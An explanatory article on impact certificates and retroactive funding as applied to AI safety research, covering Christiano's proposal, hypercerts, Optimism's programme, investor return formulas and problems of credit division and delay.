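# Impact certificates and retroactive funding for AI safety research

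## Paying for work after its results are known

Retroactive funding pays for finished work based on an evaluation of what it achieved. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a defined piece of work. Its owner can sell the claim, whole or in shares, to a donor who wants to reward the result. An investor who expects such a donor may buy it early. Several of the people who developed these ideas also work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They have considered applying the ideas to AI safety research, which aims to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, up to a catastrophe for humanity.

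Most funding for AI safety research now comes as prospective grants. A foundation reads a proposal, forecasts what the project will be worth, and pays before the work begins.

### Why funders of AI safety research learn slowly

Suppose a foundation has to choose between funding a team that studies the inner workings of language models and a think tank that drafts rules for the companies that build them. Both can explain how their work would lower the risk of catastrophe, but neither can show that it does. If thirty years pass without a catastrophe, the research may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence comes too late to use. A foundation could keep choosing badly for as long as it exists without finding out, and a researcher on a useless line of work would be no more likely to notice.

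Some other fields of charity have more evidence for judging results. GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health, describes "lookbacks", reviews in which staff compare what they expected of a grant with what they think happened once at least some of the work was complete. After a disappointing result, they change their approach to similar grants or do more research. They also count a surprisingly good result as an error, since it suggests that they may be giving too little to similar programmes. Jack Lewars writes in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that GiveWell began these reviews only in 2025, and that some grants turned out much better than the models had predicted and some worse. These forecasts were wrong even though global health charities can count clinic visits and vaccines, so there is little reason to expect better forecasts in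 AI safety research, where there is less to count.

Lewars, who advises large donors, also reports a survey by Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin. It covered 22 major donors who "earn to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate. Thirteen of them could not tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything, including four of the six who work at frontier AI companies and are about as close to the technology as anyone. The sample is small, and the question was about policy work rather than technical research.

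Lewars puts much of the blame on donors. He writes that illegibility "is a choice donors make", because they model a grant carefully beforehand and then rarely check the results. One organisation told a client of his that it had made 20 policy recommendations, and admitted only when pressed that no more than a fifth had been even partly implemented. He wants donors and grantees to agree on a few indicators in writing before the donor pays, assign a probability to each, and score them once a year.

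That would help, but it answers a narrower question than the one the foundation started with. A donor can find out fairly soon whether a bill passed, but it is much harder to establish whether the bill made a catastrophe less likely. Lewars accepts that no monitoring plan will settle whether slowing AI development does good when reasonable people disagree about it.

### Letting later evaluators decide

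In retroactive funding, a funder announces that it will later pay for good work, and evaluators set the amounts after seeing the results, when they may know more. Optimism, an organisation that runs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has used this method to pay for software. Its programme is based on the premise that people agree more easily about what has been useful than about what might be useful, according to Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works*.

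*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a research agenda, says that hindsight reduces uncertainty but that measurement remains difficult. Hypercerts are digital impact certificates in a standard format that records who did what work, when, and with what rights attached. Their documentation, *Retrospective Impact Funding*, says that paying afterwards is preferable only if uncertainty resolves over time. If a later evaluator would know no more than the grantmaker did at the start, paying afterwards only adds complexity, and a grant or milestone payments would work better.

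AI safety research begins with a lot of uncertainty, but the condition requires some of that uncertainty to be resolved before the funder pays. After five years, an evaluator might know whether other researchers had replicated a result and whether AI companies had adopted the method. These are measurable proxies for the value the evaluator cares about, which is the reduction in risk. A good part of the case for retroactive funding in this field depends on how well such proxies track that reduction.

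Another argument for paying afterward is that it takes less administration. Ben Hoffman recounts asing Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI, whether it might fund some of his work after he had completed it. Grace replied that in principle this sounded like a much better deal than paying in advance, in large part because it would take less management effort. Hoffman also liked the idea because he would worry less about checking in and fulfilling promises. This arrangement suits researchers who can afford to wait for the money, but many cannot, and projects that need staff or computing power have bills from the first month.

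### Grants, prizes, retroactive funding and impact markets

With a prospective grant, the researcher has money at the start and the funder bears the loss if the project comes to nothing.

A prize pays for work after it is done. The sponsor announces a task or a contest, names a sum, and pays whoever meets the terms. Competitors cover their own costs, and most of them get nothing back. The sponsor also has to define success in advance, which is easy enough for the proof of a known conjecture but harder in a young field where choosing the right question is a large part of the work.

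Retroactive funding without certificates has no set task. The funder reviews finished work of some broad kind and pays for whatever proved valuable. Ben Kuhn, who sold half the impact of a literature review in an early trial, compared it to funding someone to do something, except that the money comes afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, the blogger Scott Alexander remarks that simple retroactive funding of good forum posts is just a prize for good forum posts. He objects that it leaves useful projects without money when they need it. At best, he thinks, it encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

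An impact market is meant to fill that gap. Investors pay for the work early in exchange for certificates, which they hope to sell later to a retro funder. A retro funder is a donor or foundation that buys certificates for their social value and doesn't plan to resell them.

Alexander illustrates the idea with malaria. A founder has a plan to end the disease in Senegal. It will cost $1 million and, if it works, produce benefits worth $5 million for the Senegalese. Ordinary foundations are unimpressed, so the founder goes to venture capitalists with experience in biotechnology, who like the plan and buy all the shares in it for $1 million. The founder spends the money and cures malaria in Senegal. Foundations can now see that the work did $5 million worth of good, so they pay the founder that amount, and the founder passes it on to the investors. In this version the investors keep the whole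 gain of $4 million, but different prices would divide it differently among the parties.

Retroactive funding is attractive because the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed. A foundation that gives grants for health projects does, and it may have no epidemiologists on staff. It can hire or consult some, but Alexander observes that there is no easy way to ask all the world's epidemiologists what they think, let alone the economists and political scientists who might have something to add. A retro funder only has to recognise success afterwards, which he considers much easier, since it is obvious that penicillin worked and flying cars did not. Investors make the predictions instead, using their own money, so they have good reason to get them right and no charitable funds are at risk if they get them wrong.

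Alexander's malaria example is an easy case for retroactive funding. Malaria cases can fall within a few years and anyone can count them, and he stipulates that the benefit is worth $5 million and that the foundations will see it. Pricing is harder for a method that detects when an AI system is deceiving the people who oversee it. Suppose investors put in $1 million, and five years later the method works in laboratory tests, two companies use it, and no catastrophe has happened. One careful evaluator might say the retro funder should pay $20 million and another might say nothing, depending on how likely each thinks it is that deceptive systems will ever pose a serious threat. The investors know this from the start, so they will forecast what the retro funder is going to believe. In AI safety, that forecast can differ from a forecast of whether the project will work, while for the malaria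 project in Senegal the two are nearly the same.

### Incentive and feedback

Supporters of retroactive funding hope that paying for good work will give people an incentive to do it and provide feedback on which work was good. Discussions often conflate these two aims. Hypercerts lists them separately, and describes feedback as "back-propagating signals" about which outcomes proved valuable.

Feedback can come with hardly any incentive. A GiveWell lookback provides information about whether a grant worked, and any benefit to the charity from a good result comes indirectly, through later grants. The yearly scoring that Lewars recommends is similar.

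An incentive can also exist without useful feedback. If a funder promised to pay for AI safety papers by the number of citations, researchers would have a clear reason to write papers that others cite. But nobody would learn whether the papers had made a catastrophe less likely, and the funder would pay either way.

Some retroactive payments give no incentive for the work they reward, because nobody expected them. The plan behind Optimism's programme appeared in late July 2021. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*, nominations for the first round opened on 5 October that year. The promise of payment can hardly have motivated developers who wrote software before that summer. The money may still have encouraged later work, and developers learned something from it about what the voters valued.

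The main difficulty with retroactive funding for AI safety is that feedback can arrive long after the incentive begins. If a foundation promises in 2026 to evaluate safety research in 2046, and people believe it, researchers and investors can act at once on the expectation of being paid. But until 2046 they are working towards a standard that no one has yet applied. Certificate prices would carry some information in the meantime, but the price an investor pays in 2030 is a forecast, like a grantmaker's judgement, except that the investor loses money if it is wrong. A foundation that wants to learn sooner has to evaluate sooner, which means relying on proxies and rewarding research that does well on them.

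Hypercerts also argues that retroactive funding should make evaluations more honest. Once a grant is spent, the funder and the project both want a favourable report on it. A retroactive funder who has not yet paid wants an accurate one, and so has a reason to hire independent evaluators and to value better methods. This seems right about the funder, but the founder and the investors stand to gain a great deal from a flattering evaluation, probably more than a grantee did, and they know the project best.

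### A short chronology

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact in 2014. The next year, Christiano and Grace announced the Impact Purchase in *$10k of experimental EA funding*, offering $10,000 for completed projects in ten rounds of $1,000. In late July 2021, a group working with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed what became Optimism's programme of retroactive funding for public goods, which anyone can use without paying, such as open-source software. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, a body called the Results Oracle would judge finished projects, then either pay the people responsible or guarantee a minimum price for a tradable token tied to the project. The proposal thus covered both plain retroactive funding and something close to an impact market. Optimism held its first round, worth $1 million, in the last quarter of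 2021. *Hypercerts* (davidad, 2022) drafted a ledger for certificates that would work with many funding schemes, and the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) published a draft white paper the following February. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, has run certificate rounds since 2023. In March 2026, *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) called the approach the most widely adopted new mechanism in public goods funding, citing its spread from Optimism to three other blockchain projects: Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network. Owocki is an advocate, but he lists the quality of evaluation and the timing of cash flow among the unsolved problems.

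## What an impact certificate is and what its owner owns

In Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, someone who has already done something good declares that a certificate exists for the act and that she owns it. A line at the foot of a blog post or in a press release is enough. Anyone who values the act can then offer to buy the certificate. After the sale, according to the EA Forum's *Certificates of Impact*, the buyer can claim the credit for the project, and the people who carried it out have to acknowledge that they have transferred it.

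Christiano suggested that buyers should recognise a certificate only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate exists for the same work. Nobody enforces either condition, so buyers have to trust the issuer, much as donors trust charities now, and can refuse to pay if they have doubts. Christiano did not mind whether people kept track of ownership by word of mouth, on a bulletin board or on a blockchain.

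A donor who would spend $100 to do a good deed should be just as willing to pay $100 to someone who has already done it, provided the donor ends up with the whole certificate either way. Donors who use the system try to hold certificates for as much good as possible, whether they did the work or bought the credit. If nobody ever sells, people keep the credit for what they do and charity works as before. The system also accommodates ordinary grants, in which the grantmaker pays for the work and receives the certificate, perhaps leaving the charity a share, as a company's founders keep some of the stock.

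A donor who buys the certificate for a paper on AI safety owns a claim to the credit for the paper, not the paper itself. The sale doesn't transfer the copyright, anyone can use the findings, and the donor has no say over what the authors do next. The claim is worth something only while other people respect it, and Christiano expected it to carry less prestige than doing the work. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) compares the purchase to buying a car rather than a share in the company that makes it.

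An impact purchase pays for impact that already exists. In 2021, the entrepreneur Paul Graham won a digital token auctioned by the charity Noora Health with a bid worth $5.23 million at the time. The EA Forum distinguishes that sale from an impact purchase because the bidders were paying for the prospect of future impact.

### Why altruists might want prices

Christiano's first reason was that prices help people coordinate, and altruists usually lack them. A researcher choosing between two projects cannot look up what either would be worth to donors. If certificates traded, she could see what similar finished work had sold for. Someone who thought a certificate was too cheap could study the work, buy the certificate, publish the study and resell at a profit, so trading profits would fund some research into what works.

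Christiano also wanted people to divide credit explicitly. A charity's donors, its employees and the government that hands out its malaria nets may all believe they saved the same lives. To sell the certificate, they have to agree on how much each of them owns. Christiano thought this would give organisations less reason to mislead their donors, volunteers and staff. He welcomed the cultural change, though he admitted it had drawbacks.

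Certificates might also make it easier for funders with different priorities to coordinate. When two foundations like the same project, each may hold back a grant in the hope that the other will pay. With certificates, the first to see a good price can buy, then sell to the other later if the other values the work more. A foundation that likes only part of what an organisation does can buy the certificates for that part.

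Research was an application Christiano particularly cared about. A research group would employ scientists in return for some of their certificates and sell these to funding agencies or philanthropists. An AI safety institute could in principle work this way. He also warned that payment might weaken people's wish to do good for its own sake, and that certificates might give them something new to fight over.

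### The lowest price a seller should accept

Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Losing a certificate*, proposed that a seller should treat losing the certificate as if it undid the good that her project did. Without this rule, even $1 would look like a gain to a seller whose work is finished, because her paper exists whether or not she sells the certificate.

The rule implies a minimum price of *C*, the lowest cost at which the seller could do the same amount of good again. If she sells at price *p* and counts the original good as lost, she can spend *C* to replace it and keep *p* − *C*, so she is no worse off as long as *p* is at least *C*. The project's original cost does not affect this minimum. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Certificates of impact*, likewise advised sellers to consider how much money they would want for doing something else equally impactful.

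Suppose a researcher has written a review of methods for testing AI systems. She thinks it did as much good as a $1,000 gift to a malaria charity, and she knows no cheaper way to do that much good. Her minimum price for the certificate is therefore $1,000. If a donor offers $700, she declines, because she would need another $300 to replace the good she sold. If he offers $1,200, she accepts, gives $1,000 to the charity and keeps $200. The donor thinks the review did as much good as an $1,800 gift to the same charity, so any price between $1,000 and $1,800 would suit them both. For half the certificate, all these figures would halve.

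Christiano and Grace argued that in a market with many buyers and sellers, the price should equal both the cost of producing a little more of the same impact and what the marginal donor will pay for it. Without the rule, sellers might take any offer because their work was already finished. The price could then fall below the cost of writing a review, and the next researcher would have no financial reason to write one.

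They conceded that someone who judges actions purely by their consequences should, in a sense, always take the money. A very low offer may be a sign that she should give the money straight back, presumably because the buyer has a better use for it.

Kuhn followed the rule when he sold half of his literature review in 2015. In his application, he named the smallest sum for which he would undo its impact. The buyers used that figure in their auction only to decide whether to buy, so he could not raise his payment by exaggerating. *Impact purchase first round results* put the price of an investigation as good as his at about $1,200, which was meant to cover the full cost of the labour. An altruist will often write a review for less than her time is worth because she wants it to exist. Under the rule, she gives up that satisfaction when she sells, so the price has to make up for it.

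### How hypercerts define the claim

Christiano's conditions assume that people can tell which work a certificate covers, but this is often unclear. A certificate for "our interpretability research in 2025" may or may not include a paper that the team drafted in 2024 and published in spring 2025.

Hypercerts were an attempt to remove this ambiguity. According to Protocol Labs, David Dalrymple (davidad) introduced them at Funding the Commons. The first version of the standard, described in the Hypercerts glossary, requires six fields, which might read as follows for an AI safety paper.

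| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Contributors | The paper's four authors |
| Scope of work | Research and writing for the paper, excluding the software released with it |
| Time of work | 1 January to 30 September 2025 |
| Scope of impact | All |
| Time of impact | From 1 January 2025, with no end date |
| Rights | Public display of support |

The entries for work describe what people did, and the entries for impact specify which effects of that work the certificate covers. The contributor cannot leave out harmful effects. In an example from the white paper that grew out of davidad's idea, someone protects the trees in a certain area. One hypercert can cover the effect on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and another can cover everything else, so a buyer interested in biodiversity can buy only the second.

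A hypercert also doesn't record the size of the impact. It can record that someone protected 200 trees in 2022, but the claim that this removed five tons of carbon dioxide belongs in a separate evaluation. Another evaluator may find that some of the trees were unhealthy and estimate four tons, which would not change the certificate. Evaluators could disagree far more about the impact of a safety paper.

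The rights field determines whether the owner gets anything besides credit. Every owner can show support for the work, because the record is public. The contributors may add a right to later rewards or to income from intellectual property, and they can also restrict resale. An investor who hopes to sell to a retroactive funder would need to check the added rights and any resale restrictions before buying.

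Hypercerts must not overlap, or two people could buy the same right. Hypercerts' *A Consistent Impact Space* describes two certificates on different blockchains with the same contributor and dates. One covers work on IPFS, a system for storing and sharing files, and the other covers a particular implementation of it. The implementation is part of the IPFS work, so a retroactive funder who bought both certificates would pay for it twice. The contributor could avoid this by excluding the implementation from the first certificate. In the original design, owners could split or merge hypercerts, but they could never withdraw a claim once made.

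An owner could, however, retire a hypercert by sending it to a special address from which nobody can transfer it. The record remains public and shows that the owner is the final buyer. A retro funder has no use for resale anyway, and can retire the certificate to assure others that it will not be sold again.

### What hypercerts are used for now

Much of this describes hypercerts as tokens on a blockchain, but during 2025 the project moved to AT Protocol, the open data system on which the social network Bluesky runs (Hypercerts Foundation, 2025). The project now describes a hypercert as a data record, "not a token". The record covers who did what, when and where. Its core no longer includes the scope and time of the impact, though other people can attach measurements and evaluations.

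Hypercerts' *Core Data Model* still lists turning such a record into a token as not yet implemented. According to Hypercerts' *Funding & Value Flow*, funders can already get a receipt showing who paid for which work, but creating one is voluntary. A receipt proves that someone paid but does not give that person a share to sell to a retro funder.

The recent uses fit this description. Hypercerts' *Announcements* (2025) advertised $20,000 in matching money for conservation and restoration projects on Gitcoin, a platform that funds public goods. Applicants had to report on their impact over the previous year and a half, so the round did consider finished work. It accepted 29 projects, according to *Ecocerts Development Update*.

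In 2026 the Hypercerts Foundation described a planned crowdfunding campaign by Ma Earth for 100 land projects, with $500,000 in matching funds. Protocol Labs was saving research grant applications as hypercerts. In an experiment called Simocracy, participants created AI agents that discussed proposals, each with its own hypercert, and divided $5,000 among the proposals. These uses help funders find and compare projects, often before the work begins. The Foundation did not describe any investors buying shares early, as investors in an impact market would.

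### Dividing the credit for a safety paper

Suppose four researchers at two institutions publish a method for detecting deception in AI systems. They got the idea from a blog post that its author wrote unpaid in her spare time. Two years later, an AI laboratory uses the method to find a dangerous flaw in a model before releasing it.

Under Christiano's conditions, the four authors can issue the certificate for the paper only jointly. One author could issue a certificate for her own experiments if everyone agreed to exclude them from the joint one. The institutions may also want a share, because they paid the salaries and perhaps for the computing. In Christiano's version of a research group, the employment terms would settle this in advance. If the contracts don't cover it, the authors would be wise to ask the institutions, and any foundation that gave them a prospective grant, whether they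 expect a share before selling anything.

The authors then have to divide their part. A hypercert can give each contributor a numerical weight, and Hypercerts' *Common Use Cases* includes a research team that records the relative contributions of its principal investigator, postdocs and graduate students. If the authors choose weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and divide their share of the proceeds accordingly, $100,000 is split into $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The hypercert records the weights, but the authors still have to agree on them, which may be unpleasant if the most junior author ran the decisive experiment.

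A harder problem is that the blogger and the laboratory also contributed to finding the flaw. Suppose a retro funder values finding it at $300,000. The authors would not have thought of the method without the post, the laboratory would have had nothing to use without the paper, and no one would have used the method without the laboratory's engineers. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, so each of the three contributions has a counterfactual impact of $300,000. If the funder bought a certificate for each at that price, it would pay $900,000 for a benefit it values at $300,000.

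Checking for overlapping hypercerts would not prevent this. The post, the paper and the engineering have different contributors, dates and scopes of work, so the three certificates do not overlap. But if each covers all the effects of the work with no end date, all three include the discovery of the same flaw. Evaluators can then count the same benefit three times, even if the format keeps people from selling the same work twice. A careful retro funder would set the total payment first and then divide it, perhaps giving $60,000 to the blogger, $150,000 to the authors and $90,000 to the engineers. Another funder could defend a quite different division, and the certificates would not show which was right.

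The blogger is the most likely to lose out. She may not know that certificates exist, and a funder who considers only the certificates for sale may pay the authors for her contribution. The authors could offer her a share of their certificate. Under the original hypercert design, she and the authors could also merge their certificates into one that covered both the post and the paper. Both solutions depend on the authors acknowledging that the paper owes something to her post.

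Double counting could also happen by accident. One of the institutions might sell a certificate for all its safety research that year without noticing that this includes the paper. Hypercerts' *Defining Work Scopes* acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce the rule against overlap, and leaves it to issuers to coordinate and to applications to check. The developers plan to let people turn each record into a token only once, but two records could still describe the same research in different words.

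### Whether anyone can buy the past

One objection is that buying credit for a past act changes nothing. The researcher in the earlier example wrote her review before the donor appeared, so it exists whether or not he buys the credit, even though the accounting rule treats it as undone. If he would otherwise have given his $1,200 to the malaria charity, the purchase on its own does slightly less good than the gift, because the researcher gives the charity only $1,000 and keeps the other $200.

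When Kuhn sold a certificate for his own review, he admitted that a right to half its impact might not be worth much, since people could go on giving him nearly all the credit. But he argued that Christiano and Grace were mainly buying an incentive for him to do more work that they would want to buy. In his view, the certificate was meant to stop him from selling more than 100% of the review, which would have made the incentive too large. *The effect of purchasing a certificate* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) describes a purchase as both funding and an incentive, especially for people motivated by altruism. The money might support the seller's next project even if she had never expected it.

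This reply can succeed only if the expectation of payment prompts enough additional work. Suppose the donor buys ten reviews at $1,200 each and still thinks each did as much good as $1,800 given to the malaria charity. If the sellers keep the money, at least seven of the ten reviews must be ones that would not have been written without the prospect of a sale. Seven such reviews do as much good as $12,600 in gifts, which is more than the $12,000 he spent, while six do only as much as $10,800. Fewer are needed if the sellers who would have written their reviews anyway follow the accounting rule and give $1,000 each to the charity. Three are then enough, because they are worth $5,400 and the other seven sellers give $7,000, for a total of $12,400.

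Christiano raised the same difficulty in his original proposal. He imagined high-energy physicists whose ordinary research also advances cosmology. Cosmology funders who bought certificates for that research would be paying for something they would have got for free. He thought this problem would be worst for early users of the system. But he guessed that people leave many cheap and useful things undone, and that getting them done matters more than the money wasted on work that would have happened anyway. A safety researcher on a salary at an AI company may be in the same position as the physicists. Buying the certificate for her latest paper could mostly reward her for doing her job, while the same money might persuade someone else to write up a negative result that would otherwise go unpublished.

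The reply also works only if people expect purchases before they decide what to work on. Hypercerts says funders must credibly signal that they will buy in the future, as well as pay for past work. Kuhn pointed out that if Christiano and Grace stopped buying at the end of the year and nobody replaced them, the incentive would disappear and few people would care that they had once bought half of his post.

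## How a promised later payment funds work today

Scott Alexander gave an example when he explained the rules of a certificate round in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, would give $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. Instead, an investor buys the certificate for $20,000 and the organisers hold the conference. If it goes well, the fund buys the certificate from the investor for $40,000. If it goes badly, she gets nothing.

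The fund pays double because it would otherwise have to make two such grants, on average, to get one good conference, so its cost per success is the same either way. The investor has an even chance of doubling her money or losing it, so she breaks even on average if the fund is right about the odds and pays as promised. That might satisfy a donor, but someone who could have put the $20,000 into shares will want a higher expected return.

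### The investor's condition

Suppose a project costs *c*. An investor who buys the whole certificate at that price should do so only if

*p* · *q* · *V* / (1 + *r*)^*T* ≥ *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *q* is the chance that the retro funder still exists and pays, *V* is the payment, *r* is the yearly return the investor requires and *T* is the number of years she waits. The smallest payment that will attract her is therefore *c*(1 + *r*)^*T* / (*pq*).

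In Alexander's example, *c* is $20,000 and *p* is one half. If there is no delay and the buyer is certain to pay, the formula gives his figure of $40,000. The funders in the 2024 round planned to award their prizes after about a year, so an investor who requires a 10% return would need $44,000. If the fund still pays only $40,000, she should invest only if she thinks the chance of success is at least 55%.

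The required return depends on what else the investor would do with the money. Investors in that round could donate their winnings to charities but could not withdraw them, so someone who would have donated the $20,000 anyway might accept no return. A commercial investor will probably want more than shares usually earn, because a single certificate can easily end up worthless.

The same condition applies to a researcher who funds her own work. Hypercerts describes her as in effect "borrowing" from the payment she expects. A researcher with rent due and no savings is likely to have a higher *r* than any investor, so she has a good reason to sell.

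### What delay does to the price

The table gives the smallest later payment that would persuade an investor to fund the $20,000 conference if she requires a 10% annual return. The last column adds a 5% chance each year that the buyer disappears.

| Years until payment | Buyer certain to pay | Chance the buyer remains, at 5% yearly risk | Payment needed with that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44,000 | 95% | $46,000 |
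| 5 | $64,000 | 77% | $83,000 |
| 10 | $104,000 | 60% | $173,000 |
| 20 | $269,000 | 36% | $751,000 |
| 30 | $698,000 | 21% | $3,252,000 |

A funder who waits five years for better evidence has to pay about 60% more than the original $40,000, which may be reasonable. After thirty years, the payment is more than seventeen times the original amount, or about eighty times if investors also doubt the buyer will pay.

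These sums look less alarming if the funder invests its own money in the meantime. At 10% a year, $40,000 grows in thirty years to the $698,000 that the investor wants. At 5% it grows to about $173,000, a quarter of that amount. Waiting is expensive to the extent that the funder earns a lower return than the investor demands.

Investors' doubts about the buyer also increase the payment it has to promise. Suppose a foundation knows it will still exist in twenty years and intends to pay, but investors think it has a 5% chance of disappearing each year. It has to offer $751,000 where a fully trusted foundation could offer $269,000, and the extra $482,000 doesn't buy any more research.

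The formula also treats *V* as fixed, though it may depend on how many other people invest. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a funder who sets aside $1 million for successful projects. If investors put in a total of $1 million, they break even on average. If latecomers then add $9 million, all investors can expect to get back only ten cents on the dollar, including the early ones, who had expected more. A cap on total investment would prevent this but leave some good projects unfunded.

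### When investors can do better than a grantmaker

If the investor and the fund agree about a project's odds of success and spend the same effort checking proposals, the certificate does what a grant would have done, but with a delay and some extra paperwork. The scheme only helps if investors know more than the funder or can find things out with less effort.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines many malaria charities that each want $1 million. A quarter of them will succeed, but the funder can't tell which, so it spends $4 million on grants for each success. An investor who is twice as good at choosing spends only $2 million. Both are better off if the funder buys a successful charity's certificate from the investor for any price between $2 million and $4 million.

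His example leaves out delay, which narrows the range of prices that suit both sides. If the investor requires a return of 10% a year, her minimum rises from $2 million to the funder's maximum of $4 million in a little over seven years, and after that no price works. If the funder's money earns 5% a year while the funder waits, the maximum rises too, and the range takes about fifteen years to close. If the investor also sees a 5% chance each year that the funder will disappear, the range again closes in about seven years.

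Long waits are therefore feasible only when the investor is much more confident of success than the fund is. The Long-Term Future Fund gives the conference a 50% chance, so even an investor who is sure of success is only twice as confident. If the fund sticks to $40,000, she should not wait much more than seven years, or five if she worries about the fund's survival. If the fund gives a research project a 5% chance, an investor who puts the chance at 50% could wait about 24 years for a payment of twenty times the cost, or nearly 16 with the same worry about the fund. But she would have to be right about a project that professional grantmakers think is unlikely to succeed.

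Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a project to build an impact market, makes a similar point about track records. If a charity has done the same thing well ten times out of ten, the funder may give the eleventh attempt a 99% chance of success and the investor 99.5%. The investor's better information is then worth about half a percent, less than she could earn elsewhere. If the applicant is unknown, the funder might estimate 10% and the investor 20%, so the investor would expect to double her money. Drescher concluded that impact markets suit individuals and young charities, and that investors will see little point in funding projects whose chance of success is already above 80 or 90%.

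A trade can also be possible when the investor is no better than the fund at judging proposals but can assess them for less money. Suppose that each conference costs $20,000 and that the fund would spend $5,000 on assessing each proposal, while an investor who already knows the organisers would spend $1,000. Both think the chance of success is 50%, so the fund's cost per success is $50,000 and the investor's is $42,000. If she requires a 10% annual return, she needs $46,200 after one year, which leaves $3,800 to share, minus whatever the fund spends on judging the finished conference. After two years she needs $50,820, which is more than the fund would spend per success on its own, so there is nothing left to share.

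In AI safety, the people with this kind of knowledge would be former supervisors, colleagues and perhaps housemates. Drescher's examples included roommates who earn enough to advance a researcher's rent for a year. But many of the best-informed people could tell the fund what they know, and the fund could then make a better grant. The certificate has an advantage only when the fund has no reason to trust these people or they have no reason to contact it. *What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 retrospective from Manifund, also reports that few people had the skills of an angel investor.

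### Drescher's estimates

Drescher hoped for far larger gains. She wrote that impact markets could, for several reasons, make "hits-based" funders 10 to 100 times more efficient. These funders expect most of their grants to fail and a few to succeed greatly.

| Source of the gain | Drescher's estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The funder doesn't pay for failures | 5 to 10 times | Only 10 to 20% of projects succeed |
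| The funder doesn't assess teams | 2 times | Assessing teams takes half its time |
| The funder keeps its money for longer | 1.5 times | The money earns a return meanwhile |
| The funder uses certificates as investments | 1 to 20 times, with a question mark | It can resell them when it needs cash |

In one of her examples, also about conferences, a funder needs a day to assess each team, and only one conference in five meets its standard. By waiting, the funder saves five days of work for each success and avoids paying for the four that fail. It could therefore pay five times the original price and still be slightly better off.

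But the funder can't keep the fivefold saving. If each conference costs $20,000, five grants cost $100,000 and yield one success. An investor who chooses no better than the funder also spends $100,000 per success, and she won't knowingly sell for less. The funder then saves only five days of staff time, part of which the investor has spent instead. The estimate is therefore the highest price the funder should be willing to pay. How much it actually saves depends on how far below that price investors will sell, which depends on how much better they judge projects and how much more cheaply they check them.

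In another calculation, Drescher gave the investor better judgement than the funder. She assumed that 10% of the funder's projects succeed and 20% of a specialist investor's do, and that checking a project costs as much as funding it. If each grant costs one unit, the funder spends 20 units per success, on ten grants and ten checks, and the investor spends only 10. Drescher compared the 10-unit difference with what a single unit would earn at 30% a year, and found that the investor could wait eight or nine years. The comparison should start from the 10 units the investor spent. At best the investor sells for 20 units, and money invested at 30% a year would double in under three years. At 10% a year, doubling would take about seven years, as in the malaria example.

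Drescher expected evaluators to see within two or three years whether a scientific paper had been finished, published and read. She thought most of its impact would be clear after about ten years, and that opinion would settle after fifteen. On the shorter, corrected figure, an investor who requires 30% could wait for the early evidence but not for the rest. Drescher recognized that the longer a retro funder waits for certainty, the more it must pay. For AI safety, that probably means buying on the basis of early proxies.

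Her estimate for using certificates as investments is the most speculative. A foundation would hold certificates in place of shares and bonds until it needed the money, and charities would benefit in the meantime. Somebody else must be ready to buy whenever the foundation wants to sell, or the foundation can't recover what it spent.

### Who keeps the gain

A critic of the 2024 round asked what a retro funder gains from this arrangement. Suppose Alice has a project that costs $1 and will clearly produce something worth $10 to the funder. If the funder gives her a $1 grant, it ends up $9 better off. If it instead pays the full $10 value of the finished work, it gains nothing. The $9 goes to whichever investor reached Alice first, or to Alice herself if she can find the initial $1.

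Alexander had already worried about this in Astral Codex Ten. If everyone knows a $1 million project will be worth $5 million, the first people to see the shares will buy them at $100 and resell them at $499 without discovering anything. He also passes on a reviewer's example from AI safety. Foundations might think an excellent researcher is worth $10 million a year, but she earns an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary. If impact markets succeeded, the foundations might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research.

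This would not necessarily be bad. Higher rewards could draw able people into the field, and investors who can only donate their winnings will give the money to other charities. But a foundation has its own aims and little reason to join a scheme in which other people decide how to spend its savings. Alexander called himself extremely split on whether founders should get rich from certificates.

Defenders of the 2024 round replied that retro funders had not promised to pay full value. The rule was to pay the grant they would have made, divided by the probability of success, as in the conference example. Alice's project was almost certain to work, so the funder would pay her investor little more than $1 and keep nearly all of the gain. On average, the funder would spend no more than it does on grants.

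The critic described a project that the funder would never have supported. It costs Bob $10, and the funder thinks it has a 1% chance of producing something worth $100, so its ex ante value is $1. An investor values the project more highly and funds it, and it succeeds. Dividing the $10 cost by the 1% chance of success gives a payment of $1,000 for a result worth $100. A defender suggested paying $100 instead, since 99 of every 100 such projects would fail and cost the funder nothing. The funder could afford this, but would again be paying full value and keeping no gain.

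If the investor believed that Bob's chance was 20%, she needed only $50 to break even, and any price between $50 and $100 would leave both sides better off. But the funder can't observe what she believed, and once the project has succeeded, she has an incentive to say that success had looked very unlikely. The funder has the opposite incentive, because success often looks obvious in hindsight, and the rule requires it to pay less the more likely success was. Dividing by the probability of success also requires someone to estimate that probability, which the retro funder hoped to leave to investors.

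One compromise is to repay the investment in full and then pay only part of any further value. The critic pointed out that people could exploit this. Alice could write a proposal so bad that nobody gives her a grant, buy her own certificate for $10, and later collect $10 for a project that cost $1.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sketches an auction in which investors compete by asking for a smaller share. A founder needs $1 million for the malaria project, and one investor offers it for 25% of the certificate. Another offers it for 21%, wins, and later sells her share for $1.05 million when a funder values the whole certificate at $5 million. The founder keeps the other 79% as a matter of honour and agrees never to sell it. An investor who saw only an even chance of success would need at least 40% to break even, so the bids would show something about what investors believe. Alexander was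 unhappy with the design because founders have little reason to bargain hard for a share they can't sell.

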